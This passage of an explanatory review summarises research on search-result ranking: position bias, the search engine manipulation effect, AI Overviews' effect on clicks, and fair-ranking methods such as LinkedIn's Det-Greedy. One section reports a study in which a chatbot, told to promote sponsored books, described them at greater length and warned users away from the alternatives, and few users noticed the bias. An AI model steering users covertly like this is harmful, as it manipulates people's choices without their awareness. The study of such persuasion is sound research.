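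These cues seem to matter less when people choose what to open. *Credibility and Search Engines* (Unkel and Haas, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which 247 people were more likely to select a result the higher it ranked. They were also more likely to select results from reputable sources, but a neutral tone and recommendations from other users made no detectable difference.

Unkel and Haas suggest two explanations. People may follow the ranking without thinking about credibility, or they may care about credibility but assume that the search engine has already put the most credible sources first. Only the second explanation involves a judgment about the top result, and researchers cannot tell which one is right just from the results people choose.

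*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reports a more direct test, three online experiments in which 3,196 people rated how much they trusted search results about Covid-19. People clicked higher-ranked results more often but did not rate them as more trustworthy. Misinformation near the top also did not reduce their trust in the accurate results below it.

This is good evidence against the idea that a high rank makes a source seem more honest or accurate, but weaker evidence against trust bias in general, because trustworthiness and relevance differ. Someone looking for a vaccination centre's opening hours may expect the top result to be the right page without thinking its publisher is more honest than the publisher of the second result. People may also examine a source more carefully when a researcher asks them to rate it than when they are searching on their own.

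An average can also hide differences between people. Kattenbeck and Elsweiler (2019), in *Understanding credibility judgements for web search snippets*, studied how 105 people judged results on three controversial topics and found that people interpreted the same cues differently. If some people take a high rank as a sign of quality and others as a sign of clever marketing, the two reactions could cancel out in the average.

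### The search engine manipulation effect

The order of a whole list could change what people think about a subject, even if rank does not make any single page more believable. Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change how undecided people would vote, in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact*.

Their first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. The researchers used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott so that the American participants would have no favourite. Participants read short biographies of both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 results on five pages before they voted again.

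Three independent raters had judged which candidate each web page favoured. One group of participants saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last, a second group saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. All three groups could open all 30 pages, as Epstein (2023) stresses in his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *America's Digital Shield*, which reprints the 2015 paper.

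The fourth experiment repeated the test online with 2,100 people from all 50 American states. The fifth tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election. It had three candidates and no neutral group.

The table covers only the people who saw a biased order. The last two columns are percentages of all these people.

| Experiment | People | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | Increase in supporters | Net change in support | Noticed the bias |
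|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22 points | 25% |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28 points | 15% |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16 points | 0% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19 points | 8.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points | 0.5% |

The neutral group in the American online experiment helps to show that the order of the results caused the shift. In that group, reading about the candidates raised Gillard's support by 6 percentage points and lowered Abbott's by 6. Gillard's support rose by 25 points when the results favoured her, and Abbott's rose by 13 when they favoured him. So each candidate did 18 or 19 points better with a favourable order than with a neutral one.

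### Did people notice?

After the first experiment, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by moving one result for the other candidate onto the first page. It was in fourth place in the second experiment and third place in the third. Nobody in the third experiment showed any awareness that the order was biased.

Epstein and Robertson probably missed some participants who noticed the bias. To avoid suggesting it to them, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, then looked for mentions of bias in the written answers. A participant who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would have counted as unaware, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

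They also suggest that noticing the bias may have made people more susceptible to it. In the American online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45% among the 120 people who noticed and by 36% among those who did not. But with the margin of error, the rise among those who noticed could be anywhere from 32% to 58%, so the two groups may not have differed. It is safer to conclude that noticing the bias did not fully protect people from it.

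### Is the effect really "20% or more"?

Epstein and Robertson say that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by "20% or more", and by up to 80% in some groups. These figures are easy to misread. They measure the increase in a candidate's supporters, which the researchers call vote manipulation power:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of supporters before the search and x′ is the number afterwards. In the first experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose from 31 people to 46. That increase of 15 was 48% of the original supporters, but only 22% of the 68 people in the two biased groups.

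Later descriptions have blurred this difference. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), from Epstein's own research group, says the 2015 experiments showed that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% figure was the increase in the number of supporters among moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. If 40% of a group supported a candidate at first, an 80% increase would bring support to 72%, a net change of 32% of the group.

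The moderate Republicans were also the most responsive of many overlapping groups that the researchers examined. With so many groups, some will show large effects by chance, as with the candidates whom earlier ballot researchers tested separately.

Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist, criticised the paper's claims in *Watching the watchers* (2017). Slides from 2017 on the website of RPTU, a German university, cite this critique and put the effect at 2% to 4% instead of 20%. That range includes the net change of 3.6 points in India but is far below the 19 points in the American online experiment.

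The Indian result rose from 10.6% to 19.8% when the researchers excluded 56 people with "oppositional" responses. The numbers fit exactly if these people had supported the favoured candidate before the search and then switched to someone else. In that case, 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, so excluding the 56 would make the effect look larger.

Epstein and Robertson justify the exclusion by arguing that a search engine could identify such people in advance and show them a different order. That might be possible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers identified these people from their answers after the search.

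### Could biased results swing an election?

The experiments put people in an unusual position, because the researchers paid them to learn about the candidates, gave them one set of results and asked for their votes immediately afterwards. Epstein and Robertson accept that the shift may have been temporary, since changes of opinion in laboratory experiments sometimes last only hours. But they argue that a search engine could show voters biased results many times over weeks or months.

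Epstein's group later tested repeated searches in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), an experiment with 202 people. Biased results increased the number of supporters by 14.3% after one search and by 22.6% after three, so repetition seems to strengthen the effect. This does not establish that the effect would last until polling day, because it could fade once people stop seeing biased results.

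Another objection is that the Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates. The researchers ran the Indian experiment to address this, and they still found an effect among real voters who knew the candidates well, though a much smaller one. Familiarity made a difference in the American experiment too, where the number of supporters rose by 39% among people who knew little about the candidates and by 19% among the rest.

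To estimate what could happen in a real election with two candidates, Epstein and Robertson used a simple formula:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin that biased results could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In one of their examples, 80% of voters are online, 10% of these are undecided, and VMP is 25%. If undecided voters start out evenly split, the favoured candidate's share of them rises from 50% to 62.5%, a lead of 25 points among this group. Undecided voters who are online make up 8% of the electorate, so the shift could overturn a winning margin of up to 2% (0.08 × 25%).

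The Indian data imply a smaller effect. A net gain of 3.6% among 8% of the electorate is about 0.3% of all votes. Even if all those votes came from the main rival, the margin would change by only about 0.6 percentage points. That could still decide a very close election, such as Australia's in 2010, which had a margin of 0.24% according to the paper.

The formula also assumes that every undecided voter with internet access uses a search engine to learn about the candidates and sees biased results. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objects that not all voters do this, and that the strength of the effect may vary among those who do.

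Epstein has since made the much stronger claim, in an article for the economics website ProMarket, that Google had probably been deciding the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. According to the 2015 paper, nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. But that figure shows only how often a large enough bias could change the outcome. To show that Google had decided any of these elections, researchers would need evidence that its results strongly favoured one candidate, that enough undecided voters saw them, and that other influences did not cancel the effect.

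Epstein and Robertson also describe their effect as large compared with that of Fox News, which other researchers estimated had moved 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates in 2000. The comparison is misleading because the Fox News estimate measured real votes across the electorate, while the search experiments measured how undecided people said they would vote a few minutes after reading about the candidates.

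### Has anyone repeated the result?

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) reproduced the effect in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, in three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and tested designs that might weaken it. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024), Epstein and colleagues applied the method to the order of YouTube videos, and the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 51.5%.

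Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than elections. They asked 1,137 Americans without strong opinions whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. After people saw biased search results, the number who held the view the results favoured rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. As a share of everyone who saw biased results, the net changes were about 13, 15 and 10 percentage points.

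The researchers did not disguise the bias in these experiments, and between 29% and 50% of people noticed it. The data also come from March 2016, earlier than the publication date suggests. Epstein and Li argue that search engines have changed little since then, but that is hard to accept now that AI-written answers often appear above the links.

The effect has less independent support than it may seem to. Epstein and Li cite fifteen papers as full or partial replications, but Epstein is an author of eight of them, including one about how willing people are to disclose personal information. Another of the fifteen, Haas and Unkel's experiment, measured credibility and choice but not whether the order of results changed anyone's opinion of the subject.

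### Is it the order, or what people read?

A biased order could change opinions even if people don't find the top pages more credible. Suppose each page moves a reader's opinion one point towards its side, wherever it ranks, and a list puts five pages in favour of zoos above five pages against them. Someone who reads only the first four moves four points in favour, or four points against if the list is reversed. Someone who reads all ten ends up where they started in either order.

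People in the voting experiments behaved much like the first reader, spending most of their time on the first of the five results pages, where five or six of the six results favoured the same candidate. They may have changed their minds simply because they had read mostly one side.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether order matters when people can easily see both sides. They had usable data from 364 people with mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Everyone saw ten results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes exploring them. Some lists mixed the two sides, while the most biased lists put all five results from one side first.

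People's attitudes changed by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale, and by similar amounts whatever the order of the results (p = 0.19). In a second analysis, the data were 8.6 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it did. Draws and colleagues concluded that people probably do not give a page much extra weight because of its rank.

However, their main test measured how far people's opinions moved and ignored the direction. For example, if everyone's opinion changed by one point, half the people might move each way after seeing a mixed list, while three-quarters might move towards the side at the top of a biased list. The order would have affected opinions, but the average size of the change would be one point in both cases.

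When the researchers looked at direction, they found signs of an effect. The table shows the results for the most biased lists.

| Side at the top of the list | Share of clicked results that were supportive | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 74% | 0.50 points more supportive |
| Opposing | 32% | 0.17 points more opposed |

The difference in attitudes could be due to chance (p = 0.01). Draws and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it would not have met the strict threshold of 0.006 that they set for their planned tests. But we would expect this difference if people read more from the top and were persuaded by what they read.

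Other results also support this explanation. People tended to move towards the side whose pages they had opened more often (r = 0.34), and there was no sign that their earlier opinions determined which pages they opened. Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages from each side, which side was at the top made no detectable difference. This was the experiment's closest test of whether a high rank makes a page more persuasive once someone has read it, but the group was small and included people who had seen only slightly biased lists.

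Epstein thinks trust in high-ranked results does play a part. Epstein and Li write that about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and that the right answer is almost always at the top. People therefore learn to trust the top results, much as a lab rat learns to press a lever for food, and they carry this habit over to questions with no single right answer.

In one experiment, Epstein weakened people's habit of favouring the top results by putting the answers to simple questions at random places in the list. Politically biased results then influenced people less. This is evidence that what people have learned about a ranking affects how much it can persuade them. It resembles the shopping game in which players learned to favour the top. But the experiment does not establish that people trusted the top pages less, because those who have had to hunt for answers may also read further down the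 next list and see more from the other side.

### What happens with health searches?

Health questions are a useful test because some answers are known to be wrong. In *The positive and negative influence of search results on people's decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked people whether various treatments work. Some people saw mostly correct search results, some saw mostly incorrect ones, and some saw none. Correct results helped people decide, but those who saw mostly incorrect results made more mistakes than those who saw none.

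Such experiments show that search results can do harm, but how much of the harm comes from rank is less clear. Draws and colleagues point out that most first-page results supported one side in earlier studies that found a change of opinion, including some on vaccination and medical treatments. People could have followed the majority without giving extra weight to the top result.

The effects of rank and of the share of wrong results are also hard to separate when people read only a few pages, because changing the rank of wrong results can change how many of them people read. Suppose that three of ten results wrongly recommend a treatment. Someone who reads only the first three results will see only wrong advice if the wrong results are at the top, and none if they are at the bottom, although 70% of the list is correct in both cases.

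Draws and colleagues describe a later study in which people thought aloud while searching for health information. The study suggests that people look for the majority view, and its participants did not seem aware of any influence from the order of the results. Going with the majority is a sensible way to use several independent sources, but it works less well when a reader has seen only the first few results or when several websites have copied the same mistake.

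Some people would struggle to recognise bad advice even if they read further. In *A user study on people's perception to the credibility of online health information*, Fernández-Pichel, Bink and colleagues asked 1,000 people to judge medical web pages. The answers were related to ratings based on established guidelines, but the researchers found worrying weaknesses in people's ability to judge such pages, which could lead to harm. If readers cannot reliably recognise bad advice, a search engine that puts it near the top can mislead them even if they don't trust a page more for its high rank.

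The Covid-19 experiments fit this account. People clicked higher-ranked results more often, and so were more likely to read whatever was there, but they did not trust those results more.

### Reading, believing and changing one's mind

When people say that users "trust" the top results, they may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Very strong evidence shows that a high rank makes people read a page more often. It comes from many experiments and from real websites, including sites that listed items in random order.

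There is little evidence that a high rank makes a page more believable once someone has read it. The largest direct test found no increase in trust, and the 77 people who read both sides equally showed no sign of one. The eye-tracking experiments suggest that rank may still affect which of several plausible results looks most relevant.

There is good evidence that the order of search results can shift undecided people's opinions immediately after a search, at least when most of the top results support one side. The effect is probably much smaller for people who already know the subject well, and nobody has shown how long it lasts or whether it has changed the result of an election.

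A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same pages to read in full and tell them a randomly assigned rank for each page. Any difference in belief would then have to come from the rank.

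## What changes when an AI-written answer sits above the results?

In most of the experiments so far, the first item on the page was a link like the ones below it. Since 2024, Google has put an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches. Unlike a top-ranked link, the summary can answer the question on the results page, so people may have no reason to click. If people give it more attention than they used to give the first link, the cause could be its position or its contents.

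### Where people look

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people in Melbourne in November and December 2025 for *An Eye Tracking Study*. Each person did ten tasks. In each one, they read a short scenario, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity, and clicked a link that ran a ready-made query. This opened an imitation Google page with an AI answer above ten ordinary results. They could open results until they had what they needed.

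On an average page, people fixated on the AI answer for a total of 27 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for all ten results together. The results had 2.8 times as many words, so the AI answer's length does not explain the extra attention it got. The table shows fixation time per word.

| Part of the page | Milliseconds per word |
|---|---|
| AI answer | 170 |
| Result 1 | 99.5 |
| Result 2 | 70 |
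| Result 3 | 55 |
| Result 4 | 47 |
| Result 5 | 48 |
| Result 6 | 42 |
| Result 7 | 36 |
| Result 8 | 47 |
| Result 9 | 54 |
| Result 10 | 45 |

Attention to the ordinary results still fell with rank, as in the older eye-tracking experiments, and so did clicks. The small rise in attention near the bottom is probably not real. The figure for result 1 covers all 36 people, but the figure for result 10 covers only 25, presumably because the others never looked that far. The ten results together got 34 milliseconds per word, less than any single result, which also suggests that the separate figures leave out people who did not look.

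The AI answer's lead was largest when people only had to find a fact (33 seconds against 14). When they had to interpret and summarise information, the lead was smaller (26 seconds against 19) and could be due to chance.

Looking longer at the AI answer did not mean trusting it more. Of the 33 people who answered a written question about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the AI answer, and 6 gave mixed answers or saw no difference. But when asked which was more useful, 15 people chose the AI answer and 12 chose the results. Eight people mentioned needing to check what the AI had written.

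The participants' answers about trust may understate how much people trust the real product. Google's AI answers include links to sources, but Allawati and colleagues removed the links because they did not work well with the eye-tracking equipment. Four participants gave the lack of sources as a reason for distrust. The sample was also unusual, since everyone had a university degree and about three-quarters were under 29. Participants also could not type a new query if they disliked the results.

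A more basic limit is that every page had an AI answer, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have read the same results without one. Allawati and colleagues therefore compared their data with a 2020 eye-tracking study by Wu and colleagues. In that study, the first result got 31% of the looking time on plain pages and 20% on pages with a short direct answer at the top. In the new experiment it got 9%, about as much as the fourth or fifth result got in the earlier one.

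The first two figures come from one study and the third from another, with different pages and participants, so the size of the drop is uncertain. People may also spend as much time on the first result as before, even though its share is smaller, if they read the AI answer as well. The first result's share of the attention given to the list seems to have changed little. In the new experiment, the ten results together got about 31% of the looking time and the first result got 9%, or about three-tenths of the list's total, which is close to its share of looking time on a plain page.

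### Do people click less?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

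These differences do not show that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google does not add summaries to searches at random. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, but for 53% of those with ten or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may find the answer in a snippet and leave, with or without an AI summary, while someone who types the name of a bank probably wants to visit its website.

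Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same records with a statistical model that adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. For a short query that was not a question, the odds of a click were still about half as high when the page had a summary. But two queries with the same length and grammar can have very different purposes, and the researchers say they cannot establish a cause from their data. They also collected the results pages in April, weeks after some of the searches, so a page may not have matched what the person originally saw.

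An experiment can deal with both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension and kept it for up to two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed any AI answer before they saw it and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure.

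The researchers could tell when Google had tried to show an AI answer, even if the extension had hidden it. This let them compare searches that triggered an AI answer across both groups.

| Kind of search | Clicks per search, Google as usual | Clicks per search, AI answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplied an AI answer (about 42% of searches) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google supplied no AI answer | 0.63 | 0.66 |

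When Google supplied an AI answer, showing it reduced clicks on ordinary links by 38% and raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. When Google supplied no answer, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the extension had no other effect. The groups also searched about equally often. In a later version of the analysis, which the researchers described for ProMarket, clicks fell by 39.8%.

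The table also shows that a simple comparison would have come very close to the causal effect of 38%. In the group that saw Google as usual, searches with an AI answer got 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63), so the kind of query explained little of the gap in this sample. It may have explained more in Pew's data from a year earlier, when only 18% of searches produced an AI summary and those searches may have been less typical.

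The experiment covered only desktop computers. On a phone, an AI answer can fill most of the screen, so the effect there could be larger.

Losses for a whole website can be much smaller than 38%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions as Google introduced AI answers. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. The 5% includes visits from searches that had no AI answer. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could also have affected the English articles at the same time.

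Searchers would lose nothing by clicking less if they had already found what they needed. Agarwal and Sen found that people rated Google's quality and ease of use the same whether or not they saw AI answers, but the answers might have saved them a few seconds on each search without changing their overall ratings. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people tried an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. Fifteen preferred having the summaries, eight preferred not having them, and seven had no preference.

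AI answers could also spread attention more widely if people clicked on the sources they cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the five most cited websites accounted for 20% of citations in the answers, while the five most common websites on the first page of results accounted for 47% of its links. The cited websites were also more credible on average. But according to ProMarket, links inside AI answers produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

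### Is it the position or the answer?

Allawati and colleagues suspect that people looked at the AI answer because it interested them, not just because it was at the top. They point to an eye-tracking study by Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell (2010), in which the first ordinary result got the most attention even though advertisements sat above it.

This is good evidence that the top place does not guarantee the most attention. It does not show that place is unimportant, because people may have learned to skip advertisements wherever they appear. An interesting answer could still get more attention at the top than halfway down.

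The browser experiment hints that the position of an AI answer affects how often people click. Google put more than 80% of its AI answers above all the ordinary results, and hiding these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the AI answer was lower on the page, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without). But Google chose where to put each answer, and may have put it lower when it expected people to want a website. Agarwal and Sen accept that they would have to randomise the position to measure its effect.

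Hiding an answer at the top removed its information and also moved every link up the screen. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from people who ignore links further down, whatever is above them. An experiment could separate the two effects by replacing the answer with a blank or irrelevant box of the same size.

The next table shows where the lost clicks came from when the AI answer was at the top.

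| Rank of result | Clicks per 100 searches, AI answer shown | Clicks per 100 searches, AI answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first result lost the most clicks, 11 per 100 searches. That was about half its clicks, and the results below it lost at least as large a share of theirs, as far as the rounded figures can show. This fits the eye-tracking data, in which the AI answer drew attention away from the whole list but the first result kept its usual share of the remaining attention. So position bias among the links seems to persist, even though they get fewer clicks overall.

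Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, randomised the position of the AI summary. They showed 2,004 people mock results pages about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle, and it stressed either the benefits or the harms of what was being debated.

A summary moved people's attitudes towards the side it favoured by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with no summary. Placing it at the top instead of in the middle added 0.10 standard deviations for summaries about benefits and 0.17 for those about harms. Only the difference for harms was clearly more than chance. Position made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

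The same text was therefore slightly more persuasive when it was placed higher, but including it at all mattered more than where it appeared. The experiment did not record where people looked, so the difference may have arisen because some people missed the summary in the middle, rather than because anyone found it more believable at the top.

### Do people pick the first option a chatbot suggests?

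A chatbot may suggest a handful of options instead of ten links, and people can ask it for more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the first suggestions still have an advantage. They asked regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Their software randomly labelled a fifth of the books it retrieved as "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the others.

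About 400 people used a chatbot that showed its book suggestions in a row they could swipe through. The sponsored books came first, but the chatbot described all the books neutrally. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points, compared with about 20% expected if order made no difference. This is position bias, which could come from people not swiping, trusting the chatbot's order, or both.

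Another group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. They chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which could have been chance. The difference between the chatbot and the search page could also have been chance, so there is no good evidence that order matters more in a chat. The effect may have been small in both because people choose novels by taste and can learn a lot from a cover or description.

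Wording had a far larger effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. The layout was the same, with the sponsored books still first, so the extra 34 percentage points must have come from what the chatbot wrote. It described those books at greater length and often added warnings about the others. Only 22% of people noticed any bias. In another group, the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5% still chose one.

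This makes it hard to measure the effect of order in ordinary conversations. A chatbot may also give the option it names first the warmest description, so people who choose that option could be responding to the order or the description. Nobody seems to have separated the two by randomising the order in which a chatbot names options in ordinary sentences, or the order in which it cites its sources.

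Browsing records suggest that some people look at the products a chatbot names. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online shops. Both work for the company Scrunch AI, and they did not publish how many people were in their data. After an answer that named a specific product, people visited that product's page within a day about 2% of the time, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. Someone already planning to buy the product might have visited the page anyway, although few had looked at it in the week before. Answers that named several products were followed by about as many visits to a named product as answers that named only one. Iannelli and Ai do not report whether people favoured the product named first.

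## How do small score differences become large differences in attention?

Recruiters often search for people in ranked lists like those for hotels or web pages, and a candidate nobody looks at cannot get an interview. A candidate's exposure is the share of attention they can expect at their rank. Position bias can be unfair because two people with almost the same qualifications can get very different exposure.

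Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of a place as the fraction of searchers who examine the item there. In their examples they use a standard formula instead of measured fractions:

exposure at rank k = 1 / log₂(1 + k)

The first place counts as 1, the second as 0.63, the fifth as 0.39 and the tenth as 0.29. Suppose a ranking system gives ten candidates scores that fall by 0.01 per place, from 0.80 to 0.71, and group A holds the top five places.

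| | Group A, ranks 1–5 | Group B, ranks 6–10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| Average exposure | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.85 |

Group A scores 7% higher but gets 85% more attention. The formula calculates attention from rank alone, so each group would get the same amount whether scores fell by 0.0001 or by 0.08 from one place to the next.

Real scores can be even closer together. For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) collected results from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In one list of seven men and three women, the scores ran from 0.869 to 0.834, with the women at ranks 4, 7 and 10. The men's average score was 1% higher than the women's, but the formula gives the men 42% more exposure. The researchers chose lists with most of the women in the bottom half, so this one may not be typical.

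### Sharing out attention

Singh and Joachims look for the most useful ranking that also satisfies a fairness rule. They offer three rules:

- Each group gets the same average exposure, whatever its scores.
- Each group gets exposure in proportion to its average score.
- Each group gets clicks in proportion to its average score, with clicks predicted by the position-based model.

A single order will rarely satisfy such a rule exactly, so the software picks an order at random for each search. It first calculates how often each candidate should appear at each rank, then finds a set of orders, and a probability of showing each one, that produce those frequencies. In the example, putting group A first in 56% of searches and group B first in the other 44% would give them average exposures of 0.47 and 0.44, the same ratio as their scores. The list would lose less than 1% of its usefulness to employers,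 measured by the same formula.

This guarantee holds only on average. An employer who searches once sees one list, which may have all of group A at the top. The rule also doesn't reduce differences within a group, where the first person still gets far more attention than the fifth.

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) describes a method for being fair to individuals over many rankings. The software keeps running totals of the attention each person has probably received and the attention their relevance would justify. It orders each new list to narrow the gaps between these totals, without letting the list's quality fall below a set minimum. If 100 people are equally relevant and searchers look only at the top result, each person gets the top place once in every 100 searches.

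The method guarantees the minimum quality but not fair attention. In one test where the scores fell steeply, even a fairly loose minimum prevented any reordering. The software can make up for a person's low position only after they have appeared in many lists, and someone who applies for a single job may appear in only one.

Other methods count people instead of estimating attention. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses a statistical test to set the minimum number of candidates from a disadvantaged group in the top one, top two, top three places and so on. Suppose the target is 40%. If each place had a 0.4 probability of going to someone from the group, the first five places would include nobody from the group about 8% of the time. A test with a 10% threshold would reject such a list, so at least one of the first five candidates must come from the group, and at least two of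 the first nine.

Zehlike and colleagues applied this test to XING, a job platform used mainly in German-speaking countries. The results for a copywriter search failed because the first woman was ranked seventh. The results for an economist search had a woman in first place but still failed because the next nine people were men.

### Det-Greedy, step by step

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes Det-Greedy, an algorithm that controls how many people from each group appear in the top k places. If a group's target share is p, those places must contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. When a group is about to miss its minimum, the algorithm fills the next place with that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from all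 the groups still below their maximum.

With the ten candidates and a target of 50% for each group, the first six steps are:

| Place | Minimum per group | Maximum per group | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A (0.80), the highest score |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | B (0.75), because B has nobody yet |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A (0.79), the highest remaining score |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | B (0.74), because B is one short |
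| 5 | 2 | 3 | A (0.78), the highest remaining score |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | B (0.73), because B is one short |

The groups continue to alternate to the end of the list. The next table compares the result with the other methods.

| Method | Average exposure, group A | Average exposure, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of score | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.85 |
| FA\*IR, 50% target and 10% threshold | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.72 |
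| Det-Greedy, 50% target | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Exposure in proportion to score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Equal exposure | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

FA\*IR changes little here because it adjusts the ranking only when the shortage is too large to be explained by chance. Its full version also corrects for repeated testing, which makes it even more lenient. Det-Greedy puts one member of each group in each successive pair of places, but group A still gets 25% more exposure because its member has the higher place in each pair.

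### LinkedIn's deployment

LinkedIn built Det-Greedy into Recruiter, the tool recruiters use to search its members. For each search, the software calculated the proportions of men and women among everyone who matched the recruiter's criteria and used them as its targets.

Geyik and colleagues tested the reordering for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing the reordered lists to a randomly chosen half. They measured balance by dividing each gender's share of the top results by its target share and taking the natural logarithm of the ratio. The value for whichever gender is worse off is called MinSkew, and a MinSkew of zero means perfect balance.

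| Measure | Order of score | Det-Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum shares | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | – | Within 1% |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | Within 1% |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. This improvement mainly confirms that the software worked as intended, because Det-Greedy enforces the same minimum shares that the test measured.

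The message counts are more informative, because they suggest that reordering had little downside for recruiters. But Geyik and colleagues did not report how many messages went to women, or how many women got interviews or jobs. The totals would be the same whether recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men or contacted the same people as before. Sühr and colleagues, who tested whom people choose from reordered lists, also point out that LinkedIn analysed business results and not the fairness of outcomes.

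### The outside audit

In 2023, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* announced that LinkedIn would explore audits by vetted outside experts. Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the company without its permission in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025). They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. They inferred gender from first names, and the results matched a manual check in 95% of cases.

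Women were under-represented in the top 25 in nearly every search for which the researchers could collect most of the list. MinSkew was also far from LinkedIn's figure of −0.011.

| Top results counted | Average MinSkew | Worse-off gender's share, compared with target |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

These figures overstate the evidence of bias against women. MinSkew measures the skew of the worse-off gender in each search, so it includes chance imbalances in either direction. When Behzad and colleagues put the candidates in random order, both genders' average skew was also below −0.011.

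In the top 25 results of searches for specific jobs, women typically had about 87% of their expected share and men about 104%. In random order, the figures were 90% for women and 94% for men. The real lists favoured men more than chance would, but much of women's shortfall on this measure would also appear in a random list.

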